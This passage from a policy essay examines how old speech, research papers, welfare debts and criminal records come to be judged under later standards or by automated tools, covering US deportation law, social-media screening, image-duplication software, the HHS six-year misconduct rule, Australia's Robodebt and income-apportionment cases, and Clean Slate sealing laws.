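None of these rulings depends on the age of the speech. American courts classify deportation as a civil measure, not a punishment, which weakens any argument that the government punished Öztürk under a standard it adopted after she wrote.

The leading case is *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952). Peter Harisiades had come from Greece as a boy in 1916 and belonged to the Communist Party from 1925 to 1939. In 1940 Congress made non-citizens deportable if they had ever belonged to an organisation that advocated the violent overthrow of the government, even if they had left before the law passed. The Supreme Court upheld the deportation of Harisiades and two other former members by six votes to two. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the ban on *ex post facto* laws did not apply to deportation, however severe its consequences.

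Jackson also thought the three had been on notice. Membership of such an organisation had been a ground for deportation for decades, and the 1940 law closed a gap by covering people who had quit. The students of 2024 had no comparable warning, and under the memorandum then in force, Homeland Security officers were supposed to disregard their speech. This makes their treatment more unfair than in *Harisiades*, but the measure is still civil rather than criminal.

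Civil law has a weaker protection against retroactive laws. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a woman who had suffered sexual harassment at work wanted damages under a statute passed while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court refused, saying that judges should presume a new statute attaches no new legal consequences to past acts unless Congress clearly says it does. In *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001), the Court applied this presumption to Enrico St. Cyr, a permanent resident from Haiti. He had pleaded guilty to a drug offence in 1996, when people in his position could still ask the government to waive deportation. Congress then abolished the waiver. The Court held by five votes to four that he could still apply for it, because people like him had given up their right to a trial partly in the hope of staying.

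Neither decision would do much for someone penalised for an old post. The presumption limits new statutes, and here Congress passed none; the government began to make heavier use of powers it already had. In 1952 Congress gave it the power to revoke a visa "at any time", and officials had used the foreign policy ground for deportation only a handful of times before 2025. Someone who posts an opinion also makes no bargain with the state, as St. Cyr did. A closer fit may be the rule that an agency changing its policy must consider people who relied on the old one. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 2020 to immigrants who had come to the country illegally as children, but the rule only requires the agency to consider their reliance and give reasons, and the agency can still make the change.

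The foreign policy provision generally protects people from deportation for "past, current, or expected beliefs, statements, or associations" that would be lawful in the United States. But the Secretary of State can override this protection by personally finding a compelling foreign policy interest, and Young notes that the separate power to revoke visas contains no such protection.

Free speech law has therefore given people protection that non-retroactivity could not. But it protects a post from yesterday as fully as one from 2023, so it doesn't help decide how long an old post should count. It also gives much less protection to people applying from abroad, whose constitutional claims are weak, and it gives none against a private employer, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

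### Employers' screening of candidates

Companies such as Fama and Ferretly sell employers reports on candidates' public posts, which their software sorts into categories such as threats, harassment, intolerance, sexual content and drug use. Searches commonly go back seven years, a period borrowed from a limit on old negative information in US consumer reporting law. In 2011 staff at the Federal Trade Commission treated one such vendor, Social Intelligence, as a consumer reporting agency. Such an agency must take reasonable steps to make its reports accurate, and an employer must give candidates a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. An employer that does its own search, or asks a chatbot to do it, generally does not have these duties.

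Vendors publish little about how often their software flags posts correctly. Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Newer models interpret slang far better, but a system can still flag posts wrongly if its instructions are crude. In January 2020 a worker posted parts of a Fama report of more than 300 pages, much of which consisted of tweets that contained a common swear word and that the worker had merely liked.

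Even a correctly labelled post may reveal nothing about how someone will do the job. *Social Media for Selection?* (Van Iddekinge et al., 2016) compared recruiters' ratings of job-seeking students' Facebook profiles with supervisors' later evaluations of the same people. The recruiters' ratings did not predict job performance, and they tended to favour women and white candidates. The study tested human judgment of ordinary profiles, so it does not rule out that a rare, serious threat predicts something. But software trained to imitate recruiters would probably copy their mistakes.

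A post's date is often lost before anyone makes a decision. A basic classifier takes in only the post's words and returns a label with a probability. It is trained on examples that people labelled as offensive or not, usually long after the candidate wrote the post, so it applies the later norm. "Mental retardation", for example, was a standard term in American federal law until October 2010, when Congress began replacing it with "intellectual disability". A filter that treats the older term as a slur would flag a special needs teacher who used it correctly in 2009.

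Posts also lose their context. In January 2012, border officers in Los Angeles refused entry to Leigh Van Bryan, a British tourist who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", which he said was slang for partying. A current language model would probably have understood the joke, and it could consider a post's date and surrounding conversation if the vendor supplied them. But no model can correctly apply a standard that its users have not defined. If the senior consular official cannot point to guidance on what counts as antisemitism, nobody can measure how often software identifies it correctly.

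### When an old post should count

Officials who favour checking old posts fear missing an attacker who had given warning online. Armstrong told the Boston court, "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." People applying for a visa or a job have a strong reason to behave well, so what they wrote before applying may be more honest than what they write during the process. Age alone does not make a post harmless. Someone who praised a massacre three years ago and has since learned to keep quiet may be more dangerous than someone who still argues about it in public.

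The best-known American example is weaker than it first seemed. After Tashfeen Malik and her husband killed fourteen people in San Bernardino in December 2015, reports said officials had missed her public posts supporting jihad when they gave her a visa. The FBI's director then explained that she had expressed that support in private messages, which a search of public profiles would not have found.

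Old posts have been more clearly relevant in police work. In 2019 the Plain View Project published thousands of Facebook posts by American police officers, many of which celebrated violence or insulted Muslims and black people. Philadelphia took 72 officers off street duty while it investigated, and moved to dismiss 13. The posts were directly relevant to the job because the officers had power over the people they were insulting. Investigators could also establish who had written each post and let the officer respond.

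Before relying on an old post, a visa officer or employer could check whether it is relevant to the decision. A threat that a candidate made against a former colleague two years ago is relevant to an office job, and the employer can ask what happened next. A crude joke that an accountant made at fifteen is not relevant, even if a classifier is 99% certain that it is offensive. Checking each post takes time, but it is feasible if the software passes on only a few serious posts, with their dates and surrounding conversation. If the software sends only a score, the officer or employer can't do this check because they don't know which post to ask about.

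## Old research papers checked by new software

Universities and journals judge scholars on old writing too. Unlike most social media posts, a research paper may still matter decades later because other people build on it. Copying other people's words without credit was already against the rules in the 1990s, though hardly anyone checked. Standards for images have become stricter since then. Biologists used to join pictures from separate experiments, or reuse a picture of a control sample, without mentioning it, and few journals had rules against this. The *Journal of Cell Biology* began inspecting the images in accepted papers in 2002, and other journals gradually followed. Software now makes it easy to run the same checks on papers published before then.

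### What the software detects

A text-matching program such as Turnitin looks for runs of words that a document shares with web pages, journal articles and other students' work. It lists the matching passages and gives an overall percentage, which may count a properly quoted paragraph the same as a plagiarized one. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (2020) compared fifteen systems on texts in eight languages, giving each up to five points for how much of the copying it found. Turnitin averaged 4.9 on passages pasted from Wikipedia but 2.0 on paraphrased passages, and most systems did worst on translations. Current language models can compare meaning as well as wording, so they can find much of what those programs missed.

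The matches a program finds in an old thesis also depend on its database. In the same test, only one system found a Czech student thesis from 2010 that was freely available on a university's website. If a web page copied text from a 1995 thesis, a program that ignores dates will report the thesis as the copy. Sometimes the results are wrong. Plagiarism Today's *University Flags 95% of Theses for Plagiarism* (2026) describes a university where scholars had complained two months earlier that the program, DrillBit, was flagging legitimate work.

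Image-checking software looks for pictures, or parts of pictures, that appear more than once. Imagetwin, a widely used product, extracts the images from a paper and compares them with each other and with about 75 million published images. In *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*, the biologist Sholto David found inappropriate duplications in 115 of 715 papers. He had missed 41 of the 115 when he checked by eye.

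In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) checked a whole field for image problems. They had planned to review animal experiments on brain injury after a type of stroke, but became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals while none worked in patients. They examined 608 papers published between 1966 and 2024, by eye and with Imagetwin, and found problems in 243, nearly all involving duplicated images. The problem papers all dated from 2008 or later, but so did most of the papers in the field.

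These researchers cleared only seven of the 250 papers they had first marked as suspicious. Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* reports that authors at a group of cancer journals using a rival tool, Proofig, received 207 queries about possible duplications, 12 of which were mistaken. Neither figure is an error rate for the software alone, because people had filtered its output first. Brookes's *Misconduct Detection* lists common false alarms, such as an enlarged detail shown beside the original picture, or a preprint that matches its own published version. The tools also miss things. Brookes describes a journal that dismissed allegations because Proofig had found nothing, although readers had documented widespread problems in the paper.

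The image specialist Elisabeth Bik warned in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) that software that tests for AI-generated pictures may wrongly flag low-contrast images from older papers.

Even a correct match doesn't show how the duplicate got there. Authors told the cancer journals that 63% of the duplications were accidental and 28% were deliberate but only for presentation. They had an obvious reason to say so, but journals that asked for the original data have mostly reached a similar conclusion. In *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) report that microbiology journals found duplications in 248 of 2,627 accepted manuscripts. Common causes were unreplaced placeholder images and reused control images. The journals withdrew only six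 acceptances. Those authors had done their experiments recently and could usually produce the originals, but an author asked about a figure from 2005 often can't.

### Disputes at American universities

In October 2023 the *New York Post* asked Harvard about articles by its president, the political scientist Claudine Gay, in which some passages resembled other scholars' writing. Three outside political scientists examined the articles, and members of Harvard's governing board reviewed her other publications from 1993 to 2019. They found inadequate citation but no misconduct, which Harvard's policy limits to acts committed "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", as *The Chronicle of Higher Education* reported. Gay asked for corrections to two articles and later to her 1997 dissertation. She resigned on 2 January 2024, after critics published more examples and after weeks of anger over her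 testimony to Congress about antisemitism.

The investor Bill Ackman had campaigned for the removal of Harvard's president, Claudine Gay. Two days after she resigned, Business Insider accused his wife, the former MIT professor Neri Oxman, of plagiarism in her dissertation. Ackman then announced that he would check the work of every current member of MIT's faculty and publish the findings (Tong and Foxman, 2024, *Bill Ackman vows plagiarism checks on MIT president and faculty*). He planned to use AI, and to check MIT's administrators and board as well (Fox Business, *Bill Ackman outlines MIT plagiarism probe, defends wife from allegations*). He predicted that academics would in future run an AI check before publishing, but asked what to do about papers they had already written (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Nearly three years later, he does not appear to have published any results.

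A check of the whole faculty would have shown how often such passages turn up in the old papers of ordinary professors, which the search through Gay's work could not. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether her passages were unusual. But Ackman chose MIT during a quarrel with its leaders. Someone who searches an archive to embarrass a particular institution has picked the people before finding the offence, which is the danger Justice Chase saw in laws aimed at particular people.

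In January 2024 Sholto David posted evidence of image problems in papers by scientists at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, including its chief executive. The institute retracted or corrected dozens of studies, according to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million*. David also sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The institute settled for $15 million, and David's share will be more than $2.6 million, according to WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025). Among other things, the institute admitted that a researcher had won grants with applications that discussed an article without disclosing its misrepresented images. The Department of Justice gave the institute credit for reporting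 further allegations itself.

### The six-year rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services, which pays for much of the country's biomedical research, requires universities to investigate alleged fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in work it supports. Under current federal regulations, a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practices in the field. The university must also show that the researcher probably did it, and did it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

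Since 2005 the HHS rule on research misconduct has generally excluded conduct more than six years before the university or HHS receives the allegation. *Question and Answers*, from the HHS Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these cases, gives two reasons: old allegations are hard to investigate, and the accused may be unable to mount a fair defence. HHS modelled the period on the one in the False Claims Act. (Australia, by contrast, abolished a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts in 2017.) When the 2005 rule came in, the office said that the definition of misconduct in force when the researcher acted would still apply.

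The limit matters partly because records go missing. COGR (2022), an association of research universities, complained that investigators often can't find laboratory records many years after they were made, and that witnesses have moved away or don't reply. The law firm Cohen Seglias' *The "Limitations Period" in Research Misconduct Cases* points out that a researcher who can't find old data may also look guilty. HHS once proposed presuming misconduct whenever records were missing. Critics objected that this would punish people for losing papers no rule had required them to keep, and HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2005) dropped the presumption. Missing records now count as evidence only if the researcher was at fault and departed significantly from accepted practice.

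The limit has two exceptions. The first covers alleged misconduct that could substantially harm public health or safety, so someone who falsified a drug trial may never be safe from investigation. The second, which HHS calls the subsequent use exception, covers researchers who have relied on the disputed work for personal benefit within the past six years, for example by citing it in a grant application.

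HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) revised the 2005 rule, citing AI's ability to detect falsified images as one of the developments that had made it outdated. HHS first proposed that the Office of Research Integrity would decide when the subsequent use exception applied. Universities objected, so the final version lets them decide, but they must record why if they reject the exception when it seems to apply. The revised rule covers allegations that a university receives on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 rule unless the university and the researcher both choose the new one in writing.

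The revision also narrowed the exception. Under the 2005 rule, citing any part of the disputed paper could reopen the case. Now the exception applies only if the researcher has used the specific part that is allegedly false. The Office of Research Integrity's *Subsequent Use Exception* (2026) gives the example of an allegation about Figure A in an old paper. If the researcher has since used only Figure B in a grant application, the exception does not apply.

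Suppose Figure 3 of a biologist's 2005 paper shows the same picture of cells twice, labeled as two different treatments. In 2026 someone runs the paper through Imagetwin and reports the duplication to her university. The conduct is 21 years old, but she cited the paper in a grant application in 2024. The table compares her position with what it would have been if the report had arrived a year earlier, assuming no risk to public health.

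| Use of the paper in 2024 | Allegation received in 2025 | Allegation received in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| She cited the result in Figure 3 | The case can go ahead | The case can go ahead |
| She cited only a different figure | The case can go ahead | Too late |
| She did not use the paper, and had not for ten years | Too late | Too late |

Many real citations are vaguer. If she wrote "as we showed previously" and cited the whole paper, her university would have to decide whether that claim depended on Figure 3. If the case went ahead, the university would still have to prove that she was at least reckless in duplicating the picture. It probably couldn't prove this if a student had assembled the figure and the files were gone.

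The old exception nearly cancelled the limit for working scientists, who constantly cite their own papers, so the limit mostly protected people who had left research. The narrower version makes more sense because it reopens a case only when the researcher benefits again from the false part. But it does let someone whose reputation depends on a falsified figure go on citing the rest of the paper. The limit also doesn't stop a university from investigating older conduct under its own policies and imposing its own penalties.

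### German doctorates

German universities can withdraw a doctorate obtained by deception, however old it is. Under general administrative law, an authority must withdraw a benefit within a year of learning of the grounds, but this limit doesn't apply if the holder deceived it. In 2012 an anonymous blogger published evidence of copying in the 1980 thesis of Annette Schavan, then the federal minister for education and research. The University of Düsseldorf withdrew the doctorate in February 2013, which left her with no degree because her course had led straight to a doctorate. She resigned within days. Her defenders argued that education researchers had cited sources more loosely in 1980, but a court upheld the decision in 2014.

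One argument for letting universities withdraw a doctorate at any time is that the holder uses the title every day, much as an American researcher might keep citing a false figure. But after 33 years, a thesis is weak evidence of its author's present abilities, and Schavan's career no longer depended on its contents. A university could set a time limit on withdrawing the degree and still attach a public note to the thesis listing the copied passages.

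### Correcting the record and judging the author

A note of that kind would correct the record without punishing the author. A false image misleads readers as much after twenty years as after two, and may do more harm if other researchers have built on it. A journal can correct it knowing only that the image is wrong, which is usually visible in the paper itself. But a university that wants to punish the author must establish who made the image and what that person knew, and the evidence for this disappears with time. So there is a good case for a time limit on sanctions, but not on corrections.

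The best argument against limiting sanctions is that nobody could have found many of these duplications until recently. A limit that runs from publication rewards people whose fraud stayed hidden for six years, while honest rivals may have lost jobs to them. A discovery rule, like the one for some civil claims, would meet that objection by starting the clock when the problem is found, but it would leave every author open to sanctions until someone happened to scan the paper. It would be better to keep the limit and make an exception for repeated falsification. Brookes reported more than 140 problem images in 75 papers by one cancer researcher. A pattern like that can be evidence of intent even when the laboratory notebooks are gone.

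In practice, corrections and sanctions are hard to separate. Readers often take a retraction as a sign of fraud, so authors have a reason to resist one, and journals are slow to act. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 problem papers that Aquarius and colleagues identified and retracted 19. Nine of the corrected papers still had problems. Publicity seems to help. Papers that Brookes had criticised on a blog were seven times as likely to be corrected or retracted as similar papers the blog had not yet covered. But a public post also exposes the author to blame before anyone has investigated.

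An investigation can clear an author and leave the paper unchanged. In December 2025, a fifteen-month investigation cleared the University of Maryland's president, Darryll Pines, of plagiarism in papers about twenty years old. The announcement did not mention what would happen to the papers. Plagiarism Today's *UMD President Darryll Pines Cleared of Plagiarism* (2025) argued that they should be corrected or retracted. Journals need not wait for such investigations to finish. The revised federal rule makes clear that universities may warn editors about unreliable data while a misconduct case is still open.

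A correction notice could state what is wrong with the paper and whether anyone has established who was responsible. That information would matter if universities used software to screen job applicants. A program that only counted retractions would treat an honest mistake like fraud, and a scientist who reported her own error from 2005 would score worse than one who kept quiet about a similar error.

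## Australian welfare debts calculated years later

The six-year limit on research misconduct cases exists partly because laboratory records go missing. Australians who had claimed welfare benefits lost a similar time limit on 1 January 2017, a few months after their government greatly expanded its use of automated data matching to find old overpayments. The duty to report earnings had not become stricter, but to dispute a claim about money they had received years earlier, people needed payslips and bank statements that many had thrown away.

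### How Robodebt produced false debts

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, while the tax office holds annual totals. In 2015 the government began testing a system, later known as Robodebt, that compared the two and generated a debt notice when they differed. To make the figures comparable, it spread a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights.

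Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The student correctly reports zero earnings to Centrelink for the second period. The tax office has a total of A$13,000 for the year, which averages to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real income tests), the system calculates an overpayment of A$50 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights and a debt of A$650, although the student owes nothing.

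This was simple automation, with no machine learning. A more capable program couldn't have worked out the right answer from the same data either, because an annual total doesn't show when somebody worked. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who move on and off benefits rarely do.

The government had good reason to know this. O'Brien and Chen (2024), in *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, summarise the findings of a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Early legal advice was that averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act. In pilot tests, averaging produced errors in 95% of cases, most of which overstated the debt. The department still launched the full scheme in September 2016. In May 2020 the government conceded that averaging had no sufficient legal basis. It then refunded A$746 million to about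 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. In September 2026 it was preparing to exempt further compensation, for about 125,000 people, from tax (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the financial year 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Centrelink had advised people to keep evidence of their earnings for only six months, but now expected them to produce it years later. The Commission heard that staff refused to review some debts without payslips or bank statements, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. For a time the letters had no phone number, and some went to old addresses. The student in the example could have settled the matter in a few minutes with a final payslip,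 but someone who had followed Centrelink's advice might not have kept one.

### How the six-year limit ended

The old limit gave the government six years to go to court over a welfare debt. The six years began when an official first became aware of the circumstances behind the debt, or could reasonably have been expected to. According to The Mandarin's *Confusion in Centrelink about removal of six-year expiry date on debts*, staff could restart the period fairly easily by opening the person's file and doing a basic review. Some debts still lapsed because Centrelink didn't have enough staff to pursue them all.

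The Parliament of Australia's *Budget Savings (Omnibus) Act 2016* (2016) removed the time limit on recovering welfare debts as part of a package of spending cuts. According to the Department of Social Services' *No time limit on debt recovery*, Centrelink may now start recovering a debt at any time, unless the debt had already expired by January 2017. Centrelink can still accept voluntary repayments of expired debts.

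In the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes recommended bringing the limit back and saw no reason to put welfare recipients "on any different footing from other debtors". The government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle, but has not acted on this one. In August 2025 the independent MP Andrew Wilkie and the Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne introduced a bill that included a six-year limit. According to The Australia Institute (2025), the bill would also require a person to check any debt above A$2,000 before it took effect. AAP's *Welfare reforms push to prevent repeat of robodebt* predicted that the bill would fail without government backing. As of April 2026, the Parliament of Australia's entry for the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (2025) showed no progress since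 the day the bill was introduced.

In October 2025 Andrew Wilkie also tried to add the limit to a government bill on welfare debts, but Parliament passed the bill without it. The department has since told Independent Australia that the government is considering "appropriate statutory limitation periods" for both raising and recovering debts. There was still no limit in June 2026, according to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026).

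### Income apportionment

Centrelink had a second unlawful way of calculating debts, called income apportionment, which was much older than Robodebt. The law required it to count wages in the fortnight when a person earned them, but payslips often covered a different period and did not list the days worked. So from at least the early 1990s until December 2020, staff divided the pay on a payslip equally among the days it covered, then assigned each day's share to the benefit fortnight in which that day fell.

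The Department of Social Services' *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment* gives the example of Duncan, a student whose payslip in 1998 showed A$700 for two weeks. Centrelink assumed that Duncan had earned A$50 every day. Twelve of the days fell in one benefit fortnight and two in the next, so Centrelink counted A$600 in the first and A$100 in the second. The table uses invented earnings and the same simplified income test as before to show how far this could be from what Duncan actually earned in each fortnight.

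| What Duncan really earned in the two fortnights | Correct cut in benefit | Cut under apportionment |
|---|---|---|
| A$700, then nothing | A$150 | A$100 |
| A$600, then A$100 | A$100 | A$100 |
| A$400, then A$300 | Nothing | A$100 |

Apportionment could therefore help people as well as harm them. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025) reported that the debt would have been slightly higher without apportionment in 35 to 40% of the cases officials sampled. *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025), by the legal scholar Christopher Rudge at the University of Sydney, cites other internal sampling, which found that Centrelink had overcharged 64% of people and undercharged 29%.

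The errors were usually smaller than Robodebt's, because a payslip covers a week or two instead of a year, but the practice lasted about three decades. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that the practice may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and held by about three million people. Nobody can tell which debts were affected without checking them by hand. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found the practice unlawful but accepted that officials had genuinely misunderstood the law.

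The median affected debt was A$330 and the average age of the debts was 19 years, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* (2025). The Senate committee gives the same average age. This average covers only debts that apportionment may have affected, and people have fully repaid about 97% of those, so it doesn't mean that the typical debtor has owed money for 19 years. About 148,000 of the debts were still outstanding in 2025. The department's oldest welfare debts of any kind go back to 1979, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens and crossbench join in parliament push to honor Robodebt Royal Commission* (2025).

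Since 7 December 2020, Centrelink has counted wages in the fortnight when the employer pays them. A payslip contains everything it needs for that.

### What the High Court decided in *Chaplin*

Matthew Chaplin was a student in 2014 and 2015, when he received youth allowance, a benefit for young people, and worked casual shifts at a grocery store. Centrelink required him to report his gross earnings for each benefit fortnight, which ran from a Thursday to a Wednesday. He mistakenly reported his net pay from two weekly payslips, which ran from Monday to Sunday. The department learned of the error from the tax office in April 2019. That October it sent him a debt notice for A$911.98, which a tribunal later reduced to A$806.16.

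By the time the case reached the Federal Court, the department had conceded that apportionment was unlawful. It still had to decide how to treat pay for work that spanned two fortnights. In August 2014, for instance, Chaplin received A$473.55 for a working week that began on Monday the 4th, while a benefit fortnight ended on Wednesday the 6th. Nobody could establish how much of it he had earned by the Wednesday. The department wanted to count it all in the fortnight when he received it. Chaplin argued that the department couldn't count the money at all, because the law required it to be counted in the fortnight when he earned it, and nobody knew which fortnight that was.

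Two of the three Federal Court judges found for the department. The third, Justice Kennett, thought there had to be a single correct answer under the law, one that did not "wax and wane" with the evidence an official happened to have. In his view, if the evidence could not establish that answer, the department could not include the income in a debt.

On 17 June 2026, five judges of the High Court of Australia ruled unanimously for the department in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*. For periods before December 2020, an official who knew a person had received wages, but could not tell when the person had earned them, had to count them in the fortnight the person received them. The judges could not believe that Parliament had meant officials to ignore income they knew about just because its exact date was uncertain. The department could therefore lawfully recalculate debts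 like Chaplin's without apportionment.

### Who should bear the loss of evidence

The state has an interest in recovering overpayments because the money came from taxpayers, and other people on the same income who reported correctly did not get it. Some overpayments result from fraud, which may take years to discover, and a short deadline would reward the people who hid their earnings best. When the government announced in 2025 that it would waive more small debts, it said it would still recover "every cent" in cases of fraud or significant non-compliance, according to The Point (2025).

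But these interests don't require unlimited time. The tax office normally has a year's figures within months of its end, so six years would give Centrelink several chances to compare them. Parliament could make an exception for deliberate fraud, as ordinary limitation law often does when a debtor has hidden the facts. Collecting a small accidental debt often costs more than the debt is worth, as the government argued when it expanded the waivers.

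Delay also affects Centrelink and the welfare recipient differently. The tax office's total for 2011 is as easy to read today as it was then, while the payslips that would explain it may be lost and the employer may have closed. Centrelink also decides when to run the comparison. If it can wait until the recipient's evidence has disappeared and then treat its absence as proof of a debt, it gains from its own delay. The party running the automated comparison should not be able to benefit in this way. US health officials reached a similar conclusion about researchers when they dropped their plan to presume misconduct from missing records.

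Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. According to Rudge, the Federal Court majority in *Chaplin* suggested that recipients might have to produce evidence instead if an overpayment seemed to result from their own "wrongdoing", which could include accidental under-reporting. Kennett objected that Centrelink could then reassess people after their evidence had disappeared, leaving them unable to answer. The High Court decided the appeal on the meaning of the income test and did not settle who has the burden of proof, but it said that recipients should not benefit from failing to give information they had a duty to provide.

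The High Court's point partly applies to Chaplin. If he had reported his earnings for the right fortnights, the missing information would have been on file. But he had made an honest mistake, and he could probably have said which days he had worked that week if someone had asked him in August 2014. By the time of the tribunal hearing, he remembered only some of them. Both his error and the department's delay contributed to the missing information.

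The method the High Court approved limits the harm because it can only move a known sum to a nearby fortnight. Robodebt's averaging could move earnings by many months and charge a person for a period when they did no work. When evidence is missing, a default rule like the approved method is tolerable if anyone with better evidence can override it, but a rule like Robodebt's should never be enough to establish a debt.

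A six-year limit would have helped less in these cases than its supporters suggest. *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), by Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Chaplin, uses his case to argue for one. But his notice arrived about five years after he had earned most of the money, so his case would have fallen within the limit. Most of the years that Robodebt examined were also less than six years old when the scheme began, and its calculations would have been just as wrong if they had covered only the year before.

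It also matters when a time limit starts. The old limit, which the Royal Commission wanted to restore, ran from the discovery of the debt, so records nobody had searched might never become too old to use. Wilkie described a stricter limit, under which Centrelink could not suddenly demand money for payments that people had received more than six years earlier. Only a limit that runs from the date of payment lets people know when they can safely throw away their payslips.

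Even so, six years is twelve times as long as the six months for which Centrelink told people to keep their records. Wilkie pointed out that the tax office asks for only five years of records. Parliament could require Centrelink to tell recipients from the start which records to keep and for how long, and to use its own evidence to prove any debt from before that period. Either measure would help people like Chaplin more than a limit he would never have reached. A limit would still matter for the outstanding apportionment debts. Rudge thinks the government would already have resolved almost all of them if it had adopted one.

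### The law that made unlawful debts valid

Six months before the High Court ruled, Parliament had made most of the recalculation unnecessary. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) provides that a decision made before 5 December 2025 "is taken never to have been" invalid merely because officials used apportionment. This rule covers earnings from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020, but not Robodebt's averaging. For later decisions about the same years, officials must count income in the fortnight it was earned, if they can identify that fortnight. Otherwise, they apportion the income if they know what period the pay covered, and count it in the fortnight it was received if they don't. Services Australia (2026), the agency that now runs Centrelink, tells people that it will not recalculate the old debts and that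 they may have to repay them.

This is a different problem from the missing time limit, and fixing one would not fix the other. With a six-year limit, Parliament could still pass a law like this about debts from the previous year, even if everyone still had their payslips. If retroactive laws were banned, Centrelink could still search thirty-year-old files and pursue a debt from 1991 under the law of 1991.

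The ban on retroactive punishment does not apply here, because repaying a benefit is not a penalty. Fair warning is also less of a concern than usual. Recipients and officials had both assumed apportionment was lawful, so hardly anyone can have planned around the correct rule. Recalculating would have increased some debts, and the government wanted to avoid the cost of reviewing potentially millions of them, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to waive 1.2 million welfare debts*. Rudge reports that 150 public servants were already working on the problem and that the department finalised only 83 cases in one five-month period.

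However, the government that claimed the debts also wrote the law that validated them. A bank that found it had miscalculated loans for thirty years could not pass a law to make its figures correct. *Chaplin* also confirmed that the department had a lawful way to work out what people owed, so it did not need the Act to recover genuine overpayments. The Act spared the department from having to identify and refund the people it had overcharged. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* describes the Act as the most significant in a series of laws responding to unlawful decisions by agencies. If agencies come to expect such laws, they have less reason to check that their calculations are legal.

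Instead of refunds, the government offers compensation of up to A$600 for each affected debt. According to TasCOSS's *Australian Government*, people with debts under A$200 get the full amount of the debt, those with debts from A$200 to A$1,999 get A$200, and only those with debts of A$5,000 or more get the maximum. The payment depends on the size of the debt, not the size of the error. Someone whom Centrelink wrongly charged A$1,900 gets A$200, and so does someone charged A$1,900 who should have owed A$2,000.

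The scheme covers only earnings from September 2003 onwards, although the Act validates debts from 1991. People have to apply, and anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue, which the Act otherwise preserves for some claims. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* (2026) gives the application period as 30 January 2026 to 29 January 2027. People therefore have one year to claim for errors that go back two decades, although the government has set no time limit on its own claims against them.

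The Act also leaves a criminal problem unresolved. According to Rudge, prosecutors are believed to have charged 159 people since 2018 over debts that Centrelink had calculated unlawfully, and there were probably more before then. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warned in *Submission Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment Technical Changes No.2 Bill 2025* that the bill did not seem to provide a remedy for people convicted over such debts. If a court relied on the Act to uphold one of those convictions, the ban on retroactive punishment would become relevant after all. Parliament would have changed the value of the evidence after the trial, which is close to the fourth kind of law that Justice Chase condemned in 1798.

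## Sealed criminal records and automated background checks

A growing number of American states now seal old convictions using a technique similar to the automated matching that the Australian government used to reopen old records. Under what campaigners call Clean Slate laws, a state searches its own files for convictions that are old enough to seal, then hides them from most employers and landlords without anyone having to apply. Shoplifting and trespass are still crimes in these states, but the states seal such convictions because the person has stayed out of trouble.

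Whether sealing a criminal record works depends largely on private companies. More than 95% of US employers check applicants' backgrounds before hiring, and a growing share use automated systems to process the results, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026). Many of these checks use copies of court records that companies made before the state sealed the originals.

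### How automatic sealing works

Pennsylvania passed the first such law in 2018. By late November 2026, thirteen other states and Washington, D.C. had followed, according to the Clean Slate Initiative's *State Campaigns*. The Initiative, which campaigns for these laws, counts only those that seal records automatically and cover both arrests and misdemeanours (less serious crimes). It recommends, but doesn't require, that they also cover at least one felony.

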